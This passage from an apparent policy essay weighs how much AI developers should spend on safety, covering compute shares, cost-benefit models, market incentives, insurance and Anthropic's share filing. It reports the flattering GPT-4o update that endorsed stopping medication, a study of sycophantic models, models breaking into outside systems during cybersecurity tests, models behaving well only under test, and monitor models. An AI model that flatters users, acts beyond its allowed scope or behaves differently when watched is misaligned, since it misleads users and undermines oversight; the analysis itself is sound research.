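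Supporters of a floor have only partly answered this objection. The AI Futures Project would start with a low floor to give companies time to hire. It would also let them donate compute to non-profits, but those organisations recruit from the same small group of researchers. A better answer is that some safety work needs a lot of compute but few people. For example, a developer that uses one model to monitor another for signs of misbehaviour could add more monitors or switch to a more capable, more expensive one. Each increase in spending will add less protection than the last, but the company could still use the compute despite a shortage of staff.

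AI can also do some of the research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which the company's models worked on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. The comparison is small, with one problem and two people, but if the result holds more widely, compute can replace a lot of scarce labour. The shortage would then be of people to decide which problems matter and check the answers.

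Even with enough researchers, a company can meet a minimum share without making anyone safer. It could run one familiar test on a thousand slightly different models, publish every result, and pass an audit that checks only for publication. The AI Futures Project accepts that compute shares are imperfect proxies for lower risk. It would prefer to limit risk directly, as judged by outside assessors, but thinks shares are easier to introduce and harder to corrupt.

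Gan's model of a leading developer offers some support for setting a share early. Gan compared a fixed share chosen in advance with the best fixed share for a regulator who already knew how well safety research works, under 13 sets of assumptions. In the ten where safety work does not advance capability, choosing in advance added at most 0.28 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe. Where safety work does advance capability, the increase reached 5.9 points in one baseline case, because the better-informed regulator would have required more safety work. So uncertainty about how productive safety research is doesn't seem to justify delaying a minimum share, though uncertainty about how much that research advances capability is a good reason to revise the share.

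In this model, however, a safety share that starts high and then falls works better than a constant one. A constant share of about 15% cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same cost to customers, a share that starts above a third and then falls cuts it to 51%, because early knowledge protects against everything that comes later. These probabilities come from an assumed scenario and are not forecasts, but they are still a reason against a minimum share that stays low for years while officials refine it.

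Fist and colleagues would instead have the government identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds. The government would encourage a company to move compute and talent towards serving customers or safety work only after the company crossed a threshold. This avoids slowing useful research because of a danger that may not appear. But officials would have to agree on the thresholds and notice in time when a company crosses one, and supporters of a fixed share doubt that they will manage either.

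The floors and caps of 2026 mostly address the risk that future AI escapes human control, and they are measured in chips. A developer could devote a quarter of its compute to published safety research and still neglect safety work that many of today's chatbot users depend on but that needs few chips. The one-third rule would cover this work better because it applies to money and includes ethical use, but only if companies count that work as part of their R&D budgets.

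## The view that spending should follow expected costs and benefits

The standard advice from economics is to keep spending on safety only as long as the next dollar prevents more than a dollar of expected harm, including harm to people who never use the product. How well earlier spending worked doesn't change this test. Courts make a similar comparison when they decide whether someone took reasonable care. A rule that sets spending at a fixed share, by contrast, doesn't specify what the spending should achieve.

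### A worked example

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of enabling a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, unless the developer takes precautions. The expected harm is $1 billion. Call the initial probability p, the loss L and the safety spending s, and assume that each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion:

remaining probability = p × e^(−ks)

Here k measures how effective the safety work is, and 1/k is the amount of money that cuts the remaining risk by 63%. If 1/k is $50 million, the first $50 million lowers the risk from 10% to 3.7%, the next $50 million lowers it to 1.4%, and a third lowers it to 0.5%. The best budget makes the sum of safety spending and remaining expected harm as small as possible:

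total cost = s + pL × e^(−ks)

One more dollar of spending adds $1 to the first term and removes kpL × e^(−ks) dollars from the second. The two effects balance when kpL × e^(−ks) = 1, which gives:

best s = ln(kpL) ÷ k = $50 million × ln(20) ≈ $150 million

The 20 is the expected harm of $1 billion divided by $50 million, and ln is the natural logarithm. At this point the remaining risk is 0.5%, with an expected harm of $50 million. Spending another $50 million would prevent only about $32 million of harm.

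The same calculation can help a developer decide whether to release the model at all. Even with the best safety budget, the attack's expected cost to society is $200 million, which is $150 million for safety plus $50 million in remaining harm. On this view, release makes sense only if the model's benefits, minus all its other costs, exceed $200 million.

### The developer's own share of the loss

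If the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, it stands to lose $2 billion from an attack. The best budget for itself is then $50 million × ln(4), or about $69 million. The chance of an attack is then 2.5% instead of 0.5%, and the expected harm to everyone is $250 million instead of $50 million.

The developer saves about $80 million by stopping early and takes on another $40 million of expected losses, leaving it about $40 million ahead. Everyone else is $160 million worse off. If the developer expected to bear less than a twentieth of the damage, it would spend nothing, because even the first dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar.

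The developer in this example knows the probability, the loss and the effect of safety work exactly, yet it still spends less than half of what would be best for society. Making the developer pay for more of the damage would close this gap, but better risk estimates would not.

### How the best budget changes as use grows

If the number of users doubles and the expected harm doubles with it, the best safety budget rises by $50 million × ln(2), or about $35 million, to $185 million. A fixed share of the total budget would rise much faster. If the original $150 million was 5% of a $3 billion budget, and that budget doubles along with the number of users, 5% comes to $300 million, which is $115 million too much. If both halve instead, the best safety budget is $115 million, but 5% comes to only $75 million.

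This result depends on the same safety work protecting every user. That is roughly true of safety training, because the developer trains a model once and every copy behaves better, but not of investigating suspicious accounts, because twice as many accounts need about twice as many investigators. If all safety work were like those investigations, it would take $100 million to achieve what $50 million did before. The best budget would then double to $300 million, as a budget set at a fixed share would.

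*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models companies that use AI in their own business and reaches the same conclusion as the account-investigation example. It assumes that wider use gives attackers more ways in and lets a successful attack do more damage. It also assumes that the chance of a break-in is the amount of use divided by the sum of use and security spending. With that formula, the security budget that minimises a company's costs rises in exact proportion to use. The budget also rises with the system's capability, if more capable systems get wider access to data and more authority to act. Where a break-in would be very costly, a company may do best to use a more capable system less widely.

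Developers do both kinds of safety work, so the best budget probably grows more slowly than the number of users. A fixed share will fit best at companies where most safety work is monitoring and review.

### A ceiling of 37%

The best-known result about this kind of budget comes from computer security. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) considered a company protecting information such as a customer list. They assumed that more spending makes a breach less likely, but with diminishing returns. For two broad families of curves relating spending to the chance of a breach, they proved that the best amount of extra spending is below 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect without it.

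The curve in the cyberattack example belongs to one of these families. Writing x for kpL, the best budget as a share of the expected loss is:

best s ÷ pL = ln(x) ÷ x

This ratio is largest when x equals e, about 2.72, where it reaches 1/e, or about 37%. In the example x is 20, so the best budget is 15% of the expected loss. For the developer that bears a fifth of the damage, x is 4 and the budget is 35% of its own expected loss, just under the maximum. Budgets are largest when safety work is moderately effective, because a developer needs little of it when it is very effective and most of it isn't worth buying when it is very ineffective.

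The 37% figure does not hold for every plausible curve, so it cannot serve as a general cap on AI safety budgets. Kjell Hausken found curves, including S-shaped ones, for which the best level of spending is higher, though they break some of the original assumptions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then found curves that satisfy all the assumptions and for which the best level is up to 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one technical condition about smoothness, the figure came arbitrarily close to 100%.

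For example, suppose $900 million would remove the whole $1 billion of expected harm, with each dollar removing an equal share. Each dollar would then prevent about $1.11 of harm, so the developer should spend the full $900 million. Willemson's most extreme curves are close to this case, with harm falling in almost a straight line as spending rises.

Some AI safety work could have S-shaped returns. A developer that protects nine of the ten routes to its model's weights may achieve very little, because a thief can use the tenth. Spending on the last route might then be worth more than all the earlier spending. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses from their model and assumed the company already had some security. Their result is useful for ordinary commercial losses, but it cannot show that a developer is spending too much on preventing a disaster.

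### Estimates for catastrophic risk

Economists have nevertheless applied the marginal rule to catastrophes. This requires putting a dollar value on preventing a death, and US government agencies use about $10 million. The figure reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

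*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this value to the chance that AI kills everyone. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's GDP per person. That is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget also depends on how much of the risk spending removes. Jones modeled this with the same type of curve as in the cyberattack example, except that some of the risk remains however much anyone spends.

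His main case has a 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption changed | Best spending (share of GDP each year) | Remaining risk |
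|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% | 0.56% |

The best budget is smaller when safety work is either less or more effective, as in the simpler model.

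Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including initial risks between 0% and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, lowering the initial risk to 0.1% makes the best budget zero.

These amounts are far more than any single developer could afford. One per cent of US GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about nine times Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the first half of 2026. Jones's estimates are therefore about what a whole society should spend. They also depend on researchers being able to use such sums well, and no one has ever spent close to that much on AI safety. The estimates are good evidence that a 1% risk of extinction would justify spending much more than at present if money can reduce that risk, but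 they give little indication of whether the right amount is 1% of GDP or 15%.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

Another approach is to ask how much danger the benefits of AI could justify. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagined a planner who chooses for all of humanity between two futures. In one, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over the main economic decisions and consumption grows by 30% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the start. The planner accepts the gamble if:

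(1 − chance of extinction) × value of fast growth > value of slow growth

In the baseline case, the planner accepts only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. This means that the planner considers a future with 30% growth only about 0.28% better than one with 1.75% growth. The difference is this small because well-being has an upper limit in the model, and people with today's consumption are already close to it. Great wealth therefore adds little well-being compared with the total loss from extinction.

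The acceptable risk depends most on risk aversion, which here sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value and is 1.5 in the baseline. The planner accepts a 45% chance of extinction if risk aversion is 1, where well-being has no upper limit, but only about 0.001% if it is 2. The acceptable risk therefore changes by a factor of almost 40,000 over a range that the economists consider worth testing. Growth matters much less in the baseline, where the planner accepts a risk of 0.11% for 5% growth and 0.30% for 40% growth.

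The baseline also leaves out lives that AI might save by curing diseases. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including them would make the planner more willing to accept risk. The 0.28% limit therefore best fits someone who expects AI to make people richer but not healthier.

They also estimated that, even with risk aversion of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world invests far too little in AI safety. The 87.5% figure supports the view that effective safety work would be extremely valuable. But it is the value of removing the risk completely, and the calculation includes no estimate of how much risk a given amount of money would remove.

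### Whether customers or research should give up compute

More compute for safety means less for something else. Gan applies the cost–benefit approach to this trade-off by modelling one developer over the 18 months in which AI advances from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. At the start, capability research uses 50% of the compute, customers use 45% and safety research uses 5%. In the model, a regulator wants to reduce the risk of catastrophe as much as possible without depriving customers of more than 11.5% of the service they would have received in that period, or about two months' worth.

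Taking compute from customers immediately reduces their service but doesn't change the research schedule. Taking it from capability research delays better models, and each percentage point taken postpones the end of the 18 months by about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous capability arrives, so a point taken from research reduces the danger 25% more than a point taken from customers.

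Chips used for capability research can serve customers once that research is finished, so the delay also makes customers wait longer for those chips. The table compares how much danger each choice removes for the same loss of service to customers.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Danger removed per unit of lost service |
|---|---|
| Customers | 0.084 |
| Research, if all its chips can later serve customers | 0.062 |
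| Research, if none of its chips can later serve customers | 0.111 |

If customers would receive more than 63.5% of all compute after capability research ends, taking extra safety compute from them loses less value than taking it from capability research. Below that share, capability research should give up some of its compute too.

The answer also depends on how much of its compute the developer already uses for capability research. When that share is above about 64%, losing one percentage point hardly slows the research, so research should give up some compute for safety regardless of what happens to its chips later. In the company accounts that Gan examined, at least 62% of compute spending did not go to paying customers in 2025, just below the threshold, and the figure for 2026 is at least 73%. Gan concludes that this company should find extra safety compute by slowing capability research.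 The conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because those percentages include free users and internal use as well as research.

The case for taking compute from research also grows stronger as the amount given up increases, because each further loss of service hurts customers more than the last. Once the regulator allows customers to lose more than about 30% of their service, taking compute from research does less harm, even if all the research chips could later serve customers.

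### Why early safety work does so much in this model

The falling safety share described earlier cuts the modelled risk of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. All the extra compute for safety comes from customers, and the share is back at 5% halfway through the capability gains. A much simpler schedule, which gives safety 26% of compute for the first three tenths of the capability gains and 5% after that, cuts the risk to 52%.

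Early safety work protects against everything that comes later, and it also takes less away from customers. The developer has fewer chips at the start and its models are weaker, so customers lose less when safety research takes a given share of the chips. Gan also assumes that researchers learn as much from using a third of a small stock of chips as from using a third of a large one. If safety research needs a large absolute amount of compute, part of the advantage of starting early disappears.

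The size of the fall depends on several other assumptions. The starting risk of 75% is a judgment from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the effectiveness of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the risk to 40%, another judgment from that example. If the risk starts at 25% instead, the best schedule lowers it to 14%. The main case also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where it continues, a constant safety share leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

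The 11.5% limit on lost service is also an assumption. The model finds good ways to give up that much service, but does not calculate how much to give up.

### Problems with the inputs

All these calculations need a probability, which for an unprecedented disaster can only be a judgment. Growiec and Prettner list public estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanently disempowers humanity, ranging from below 0.01%, from the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to above 95%, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI. A group of forecasters with good records gave 0.38%. In the cyberattack example, lowering the probability from 10% to 1% cuts the best budget from $150 million to $35 million, and below 0.5% it is zero. A developer that chooses its own probability can therefore justify almost any budget, and it usually knows more about its model than anyone who might object.

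Another problem is that the expected harm from very large losses can depend on probabilities that no test can tell apart. At $10 million per death, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss is $80 billion of expected harm, 80 times as much as in the cyberattack example, while a one-in-a-billion chance is only $80 million. The choice between these two probabilities could decide whether a developer with a limited budget works on preventing extinction or on reducing harms that its users already suffer.

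Valuing a catastrophe by its expected cost is also doubtful. Most people would rather lose $1,000 for certain than accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million, even though the expected loss is the same. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses partly for this reason. Allowing for such caution would raise the best safety budget, but someone would have to choose the level of caution, and the results for the planner show how much can depend on that choice.

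The return on safety work may be the weakest input, because there is little direct evidence of what safety spending achieves. The $50 million in the cyberattack example is invented, and Jones's estimate of what a year's GDP would achieve is also an assumption. A developer can count the dangerous requests that a filter blocks, but not how many of them would have led to disasters. Without a measured return, no one can say at what level of spending an extra dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm.

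### How defenders of the approach reply

Defenders can answer that some budgets are more reasonable than others even when the inputs are uncertain. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating the calculation with different assumptions to see which ones change the decision. This table shows the results for the $10 billion cyberattack.

| Money needed to cut the remaining risk by 63% | Best budget if the initial risk is 1% | If it is 10% | If it is 50% |
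|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $23 million | $46 million | $62 million |
| $50 million | $35 million | $150 million | $230 million |
| $200 million | $0 | $322 million | $644 million |
| $1 billion | $0 | $0 | $1.6 billion |

A developer that spends $20 million is spending too little in nine of the twelve cases. In the other three, safety work is too expensive for the harm it prevents, but the model isn't necessarily safe. With a 10% risk and very expensive safety work, the expected harm is still $1 billion, and the developer should release the model only if its benefits exceed that amount.

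Underspending on safety is also a much more costly mistake than overspending. Suppose a developer spends $150 million because it believes that $50 million cuts the remaining risk by 63%, when that reduction actually costs $1 billion. Its total cost is about $11 million higher than if it had spent nothing, because the work still prevents some harm. If it instead spends nothing when $50 million would have cut the risk by 63%, its total cost is $800 million higher than necessary. So a developer that is unsure whether safety work is effective has good reason to fund it anyway, at least when the expected harm is this large.

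Some decisions don't depend on the disputed probability of catastrophe. Gan first assumed a 75% risk and put the dividing line between taking compute from customers and taking it from research at 63.5%. The line stayed there when Gan lowered the risk to 25%, 10% and 5%. People who disagree strongly about the danger could still agree on where extra safety compute should come from.

The problem of enormous losses is harder to answer, but defenders can at least avoid making it worse. Some arguments for preventing extinction count everyone who might live in the distant future, which can make any present cost look small. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that governments don't need such arguments, because standard cost–benefit analysis already implies that they should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Leaving out future generations keeps the loss within the range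 that governments use for other safety policies, although 8 billion lives would still dominate most calculations.

A developer that refuses to estimate the risk still assumes some level of risk whenever it sets a safety budget. In the cyberattack example, a developer that spends $69 million is acting as if the total damage would be $2 billion. If it published its reasoning, outsiders could ask why it left out the other $8 billion. But they could not make it count that damage unless a law or a tax changed how much the developer itself would lose. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research.

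## The view that the market already rewards enough safety

The developer in the cyberattack example spends too little on safety because it expects to bear only a fifth of the damage. People who trust the market think a real developer would lose much more. Subscribers leave if its chatbot gives bad medical advice, and a bank cancels its contract if the model leaks the bank's data. Engineers move to a rival they respect more, and investors value the company's shares less. If these losses roughly equal the harm done, the developer will spend about the right amount on safety without a law or a tax. They also think the developer knows better than any official which safety work is worth funding.

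### Why safety might pay

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, made this case in a December 2025 interview with *Wired*. "No one says, 'We want a less safe product,'" she said. She compared a developer that publishes its models' failures to a carmaker that publishes its crash tests. The footage is alarming, but buyers learn that the company found the fault and fixed it. She argued that businesses using AI in their daily work have no reason to choose a model that invents more facts or produces more harmful content.

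Much everyday safety work improves the product. A shop loses money when its chatbot invents a refund policy, so it will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes.

The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a more general version of the argument in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). They argued that makers of widely sold products often have good reason to make them safe even without the threat of lawsuits, because customers hear about accidents and regulators set minimum standards. Failures of AI used by a billion people should get plenty of publicity. But Polinsky and Shavell relied on regulators as well as customers, and mainly discussed harm to buyers.

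Investors can also punish a company by more than the direct cost of its mistake. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman found in 1985 that when US companies recalled drugs or cars, their shareholders lost far more than the recall itself cost. Competitors' shareholders lost money too. Later economists disputed the result for cars. Anthropic expects similar spillovers in AI. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company lists a serious incident involving any leading AI model, not only its own, as a risk to its business. Such spillovers weaken the incentive to invest in safety, because a developer that prevents a scandal pays the full cost of doing so while its rivals share the benefit to their reputations.

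Some of Anthropic's supporters expect competition to spread good practice. They argue that a safety-minded company with a leading model can show that its methods work, and that rivals will then copy them. They call this a "race to the top". Rivals have adopted similar safety policies, but *Two Anthropics* (2026), an essay on the company's strategy, points out that pressure from regulators could explain this equally well.

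A good reputation for safety also helps a developer hire. The State of AI, a website about the industry, describes a researcher named Coxon who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. Coxon later resigned, saying that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Employees who care about safety give a developer a reason to invest in it, as long as they can tell whether the developer is doing so.

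### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, worked out what profit-seeking companies would spend when one provider sells its model to several competing firms. Suppose the firms are travel agencies that use the model as a customer-service chatbot. It cuts their costs, but it sometimes gives unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The companies act in this order:

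1. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model.
2. Each agency bargains separately with the provider over the fee.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

Everyone looks ahead to the later steps. An agency's cost per sale, before the provider's fee, is:

cost = a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the provider's safety training, k is the agency's own, and a is the cost with a perfectly trained model. The term with b is the cost of avoidable accidents, and β sets how quickly that cost falls as training increases. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits an agency's task less well than the agency's own data does.

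At the third step, each agency adds training until another unit would cost more than it saves. It therefore has a target for total safety and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. If the provider does more, the agencies do less, but total safety never falls.

Competition pushes this target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so part of its gain is profit that its rivals lose. The table applies Tsoy's formulas to five agencies with β = 1, assuming that they do at least some of the safety training themselves. Product similarity ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

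| Similarity of the agencies' products | Safety training compared with the level that maximises industry profit | Compared with the level that maximises profit plus customers' gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% more | 13% less |
| 0.5 | 53% more | 3% less |
| 0.8 | 91% more | 9% more |

Customers' gains here mean the value of what they buy minus the price. They do not include the harm that customers suffer in accidents.

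The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays the full cost of its safety training but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose $7 million of extra training would save the agencies $10 million, and bargaining gives the provider half the saving. The provider would decline to spend $7 million to receive $5 million, even though the industry as a whole would gain $3 million. The agencies would be willing to pay for the training together, but each bargains alone.

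This shortfall can be large. If the provider charges a flat subscription, has the same bargaining power as the agencies, and ρ is one half, it does only a quarter of the safety training that would maximise industry profit. The agencies make up the difference at a higher cost while they are still training the model themselves, but nobody does once they have stopped. But the provider doesn't always invest too little, because competition makes each agency willing to pay more for a safer model.

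Tsoy also found that a moderate minimum standard for the provider would raise the industry's profits when the agencies do some of the safety training. A standard that is too strict could drive the provider out of the market. So even a model in which safety is profitable gives some support to regulation.

Adding more providers changes the fees but not the amount of safety training, as long as switching between them is costly. If the agencies can use a free model anyone can download, total safety is generally lower, because no provider is paid to do training that benefits all the agencies.

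These results apply to everyday errors, such as toxic replies and bad advice, which become steadily rarer as training data grows. Tsoy leaves out catastrophes. The main version of the model also assumes that accidents cost firms money, through fines or damaged reputations. That assumption is reasonable for a travel agency whose customers complain, but much less so when the victim has no connection with the agency.

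### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they said. They posted examples of it complimenting absurd business ideas and supporting a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the fault. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. Together with other changes, this weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the model did well on standard tests and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update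 and later called that decision wrong.

The market helped cause this fault, because OpenAI was giving users what they rewarded. It also helped correct the fault quickly, as public ridicule persuaded the company to act in days, when a regulator might have taken months. OpenAI promised to test for flattery and to let such problems block future releases.

But the correction depended on the flattery being obvious. Myra Cheng and colleagues tested subtler flattery in experiments with 1,604 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Participants who discussed personal conflicts with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They still rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that followed these preferences would sell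 more of a product that made its customers' relationships worse.

Later events at OpenAI also suggest that users had mixed feelings. When the company replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people protested because they found the old model warmer, and OpenAI quickly restored it for paying customers. According to a November report in the *New York Times*, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

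### What insurers will cover

Insurance could make a developer's yearly costs depend on how safe its models are. If an insurer covered the harm a model might do and charged careful developers less, each developer could compare the cost of a safeguard with the saving on its premium. This works only if insurers cover that harm and can tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

Some insurers have begun to do this for ordinary errors. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for companies whose AI tools perform worse than expected. Armilla assesses each tool before covering it. If a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time fell to 85%, for example, the policy could cover the resulting legal claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and regular audits.

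Other insurers have moved toward excluding AI risks from their policies. Verisk, which writes standard wording for many US policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions.

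Insurers particularly fear that one faulty model will cause thousands of claims at once. Suppose 10,000 companies each face a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $1 million. If their losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If they all use the same model and it fails for everyone together, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer faces $10 billion in claims at once about once in a thousand years. It must be able to pay those claims in any year.

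Large developers have trouble buying enough cover for the same reason. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of insurance for emerging AI risks, though one of its sources disputed the figure. That would cover at most 3% of the damage in the $10 billion cyberattack example, so even a perfectly calculated premium would give OpenAI little reason to prevent the other 97%. Anthropic has warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have the capacity to cover a catastrophe (quoted in Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

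Insurance premiums may reward safety for some businesses that use AI, because insurers such as Armilla inspect a product before covering it. Public evidence that premiums reward the safest developers is lacking. Insurance against hacking is an older, mixed precedent. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) found that some insurers adjusted their prices for a customer's security practices, while others relied mostly on simple measures such as the customer's revenue.

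### Whether buyers pay for safety

People's stated opinions about AI are a poor guide to what they buy. In a 2025 survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. Many people evidently use products they have doubts about.

The clearest sign that consumers will switch for ethical reasons came in February 2026. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and OpenAI then made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Uninstalls of ChatGPT's US app almost quadrupled in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude became the top free app in Apple's US store. The effect on OpenAI's total number of users was small or brief, since the company announced more than a billion active users in July. People were also responding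 to a well-publicised political dispute, which is much easier to follow than the results of a safety test.

Sales have held up after more technical failures. Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that its models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Mowshowitz, its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That was slow for Anthropic, but Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth mainly to unpopular models, the way one of them retained customers' data, and a strong competing model from OpenAI. Those factors affect customers directly. The break-ins may also have slowed growth, but they gave customers no obvious reason to leave.

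Government buyers have been inconsistent. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, along with similar contracts with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Wired* reported that another federal agency dropped Grok from a planned deal after the posts, but that agency signed an agreement with xAI in September.

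Businesses get protection when they have a clear interest in it. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have promised to defend certain business customers against copyright claims over their models' output. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises companies to negotiate for more protection, including notice when a developer weakens a promised safeguard and, where feasible, a right to leave the contract. A person with a $20 subscription can't insist on such terms the way a large bank can. Large companies also care about price, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that some were already looking into cheaper models.

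Investors do not seem to have punished Anthropic for weakening a safety commitment either. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, reports that the company removed its commitment to pause development from its safety policy in February 2026, the same month it raised money at a $380 billion valuation. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* puts its next valuation at $965 billion. Fast-growing sales explain much of that rise, so investors may still have disliked the change, but any effect on the valuation was small compared with that of the growth.

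### What caution costs Anthropic

Anthropic should be a favourable case for the market view, because Morningstar's analyst considers safety central to its brand. Yet the company also says in its share filing that safety can cost it money. Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks whether it could help cyberattackers, and may then delay the release, restrict access or withhold the model from general use. The company also says that its success depends largely on building the best models, and concedes that their abilities may "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures, as Mills reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (2026).

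Customers and politicians can penalise caution too. Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The refusal that made Claude popular with app users in February also led President Trump to order federal agencies to stop using it. Nolan reports that Anthropic thinks the dispute might lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases.

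Companies list almost every conceivable risk when they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings do not measure how much caution costs. As a more useful test, Sharma suggests that the finance chief work out before a launch how a 90-day delay would affect the company's cash, customers and pay. If such a delay cost Anthropic a tenth of its third-quarter revenue, the loss would be about $1.7 billion, more than four times the estimated $390 million of compute its safety research used over half a year. A developer could therefore fund its safety team generously and still face strong pressure to ignore the team's advice.

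Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". For example, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* says that if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot while Anthropic was still testing its own, analysts might conclude that Anthropic was too slow, even if the delay was right.

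### Risks that buyers cannot see or do not bear

Critics of the market view object that customers can reward only the safety they can observe. A user can tell when a chatbot is rude, but not whether the developer has protected the model's weights from theft or whether the model behaves well only during tests. The economist George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how good products can disappear from a market when buyers can't judge quality. If buyers can't tell a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one, they won't pay extra for better protection, and the developer that spent money on it earns less. Published test results and outside audits would help if buyers could understand and trust them.

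Better information would not solve the problem of harm to outsiders, the externality described earlier. Suppose a safeguard against biological weapons lowers every person's annual risk of death by one in 10 million. At $10 million per death prevented, the safeguard is worth $1 a year to each person, or about $8 billion a year to the world. For a developer with 100 million paying customers, the customers' share of that value is $100 million a year. The developer may earn almost none of it, because even a customer who understood the safeguard perfectly could cancel the subscription, let others pay and get the same protection.

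Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the filing covers the risks to shareholders at great length but contains little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti wants AI companies to publish a second prospectus for the public. People who never bought the product could then see what risks a developer was imposing on them, but they still could not put pressure on the developer by ceasing to buy from it.

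## The view that developers owe the public reasonable care

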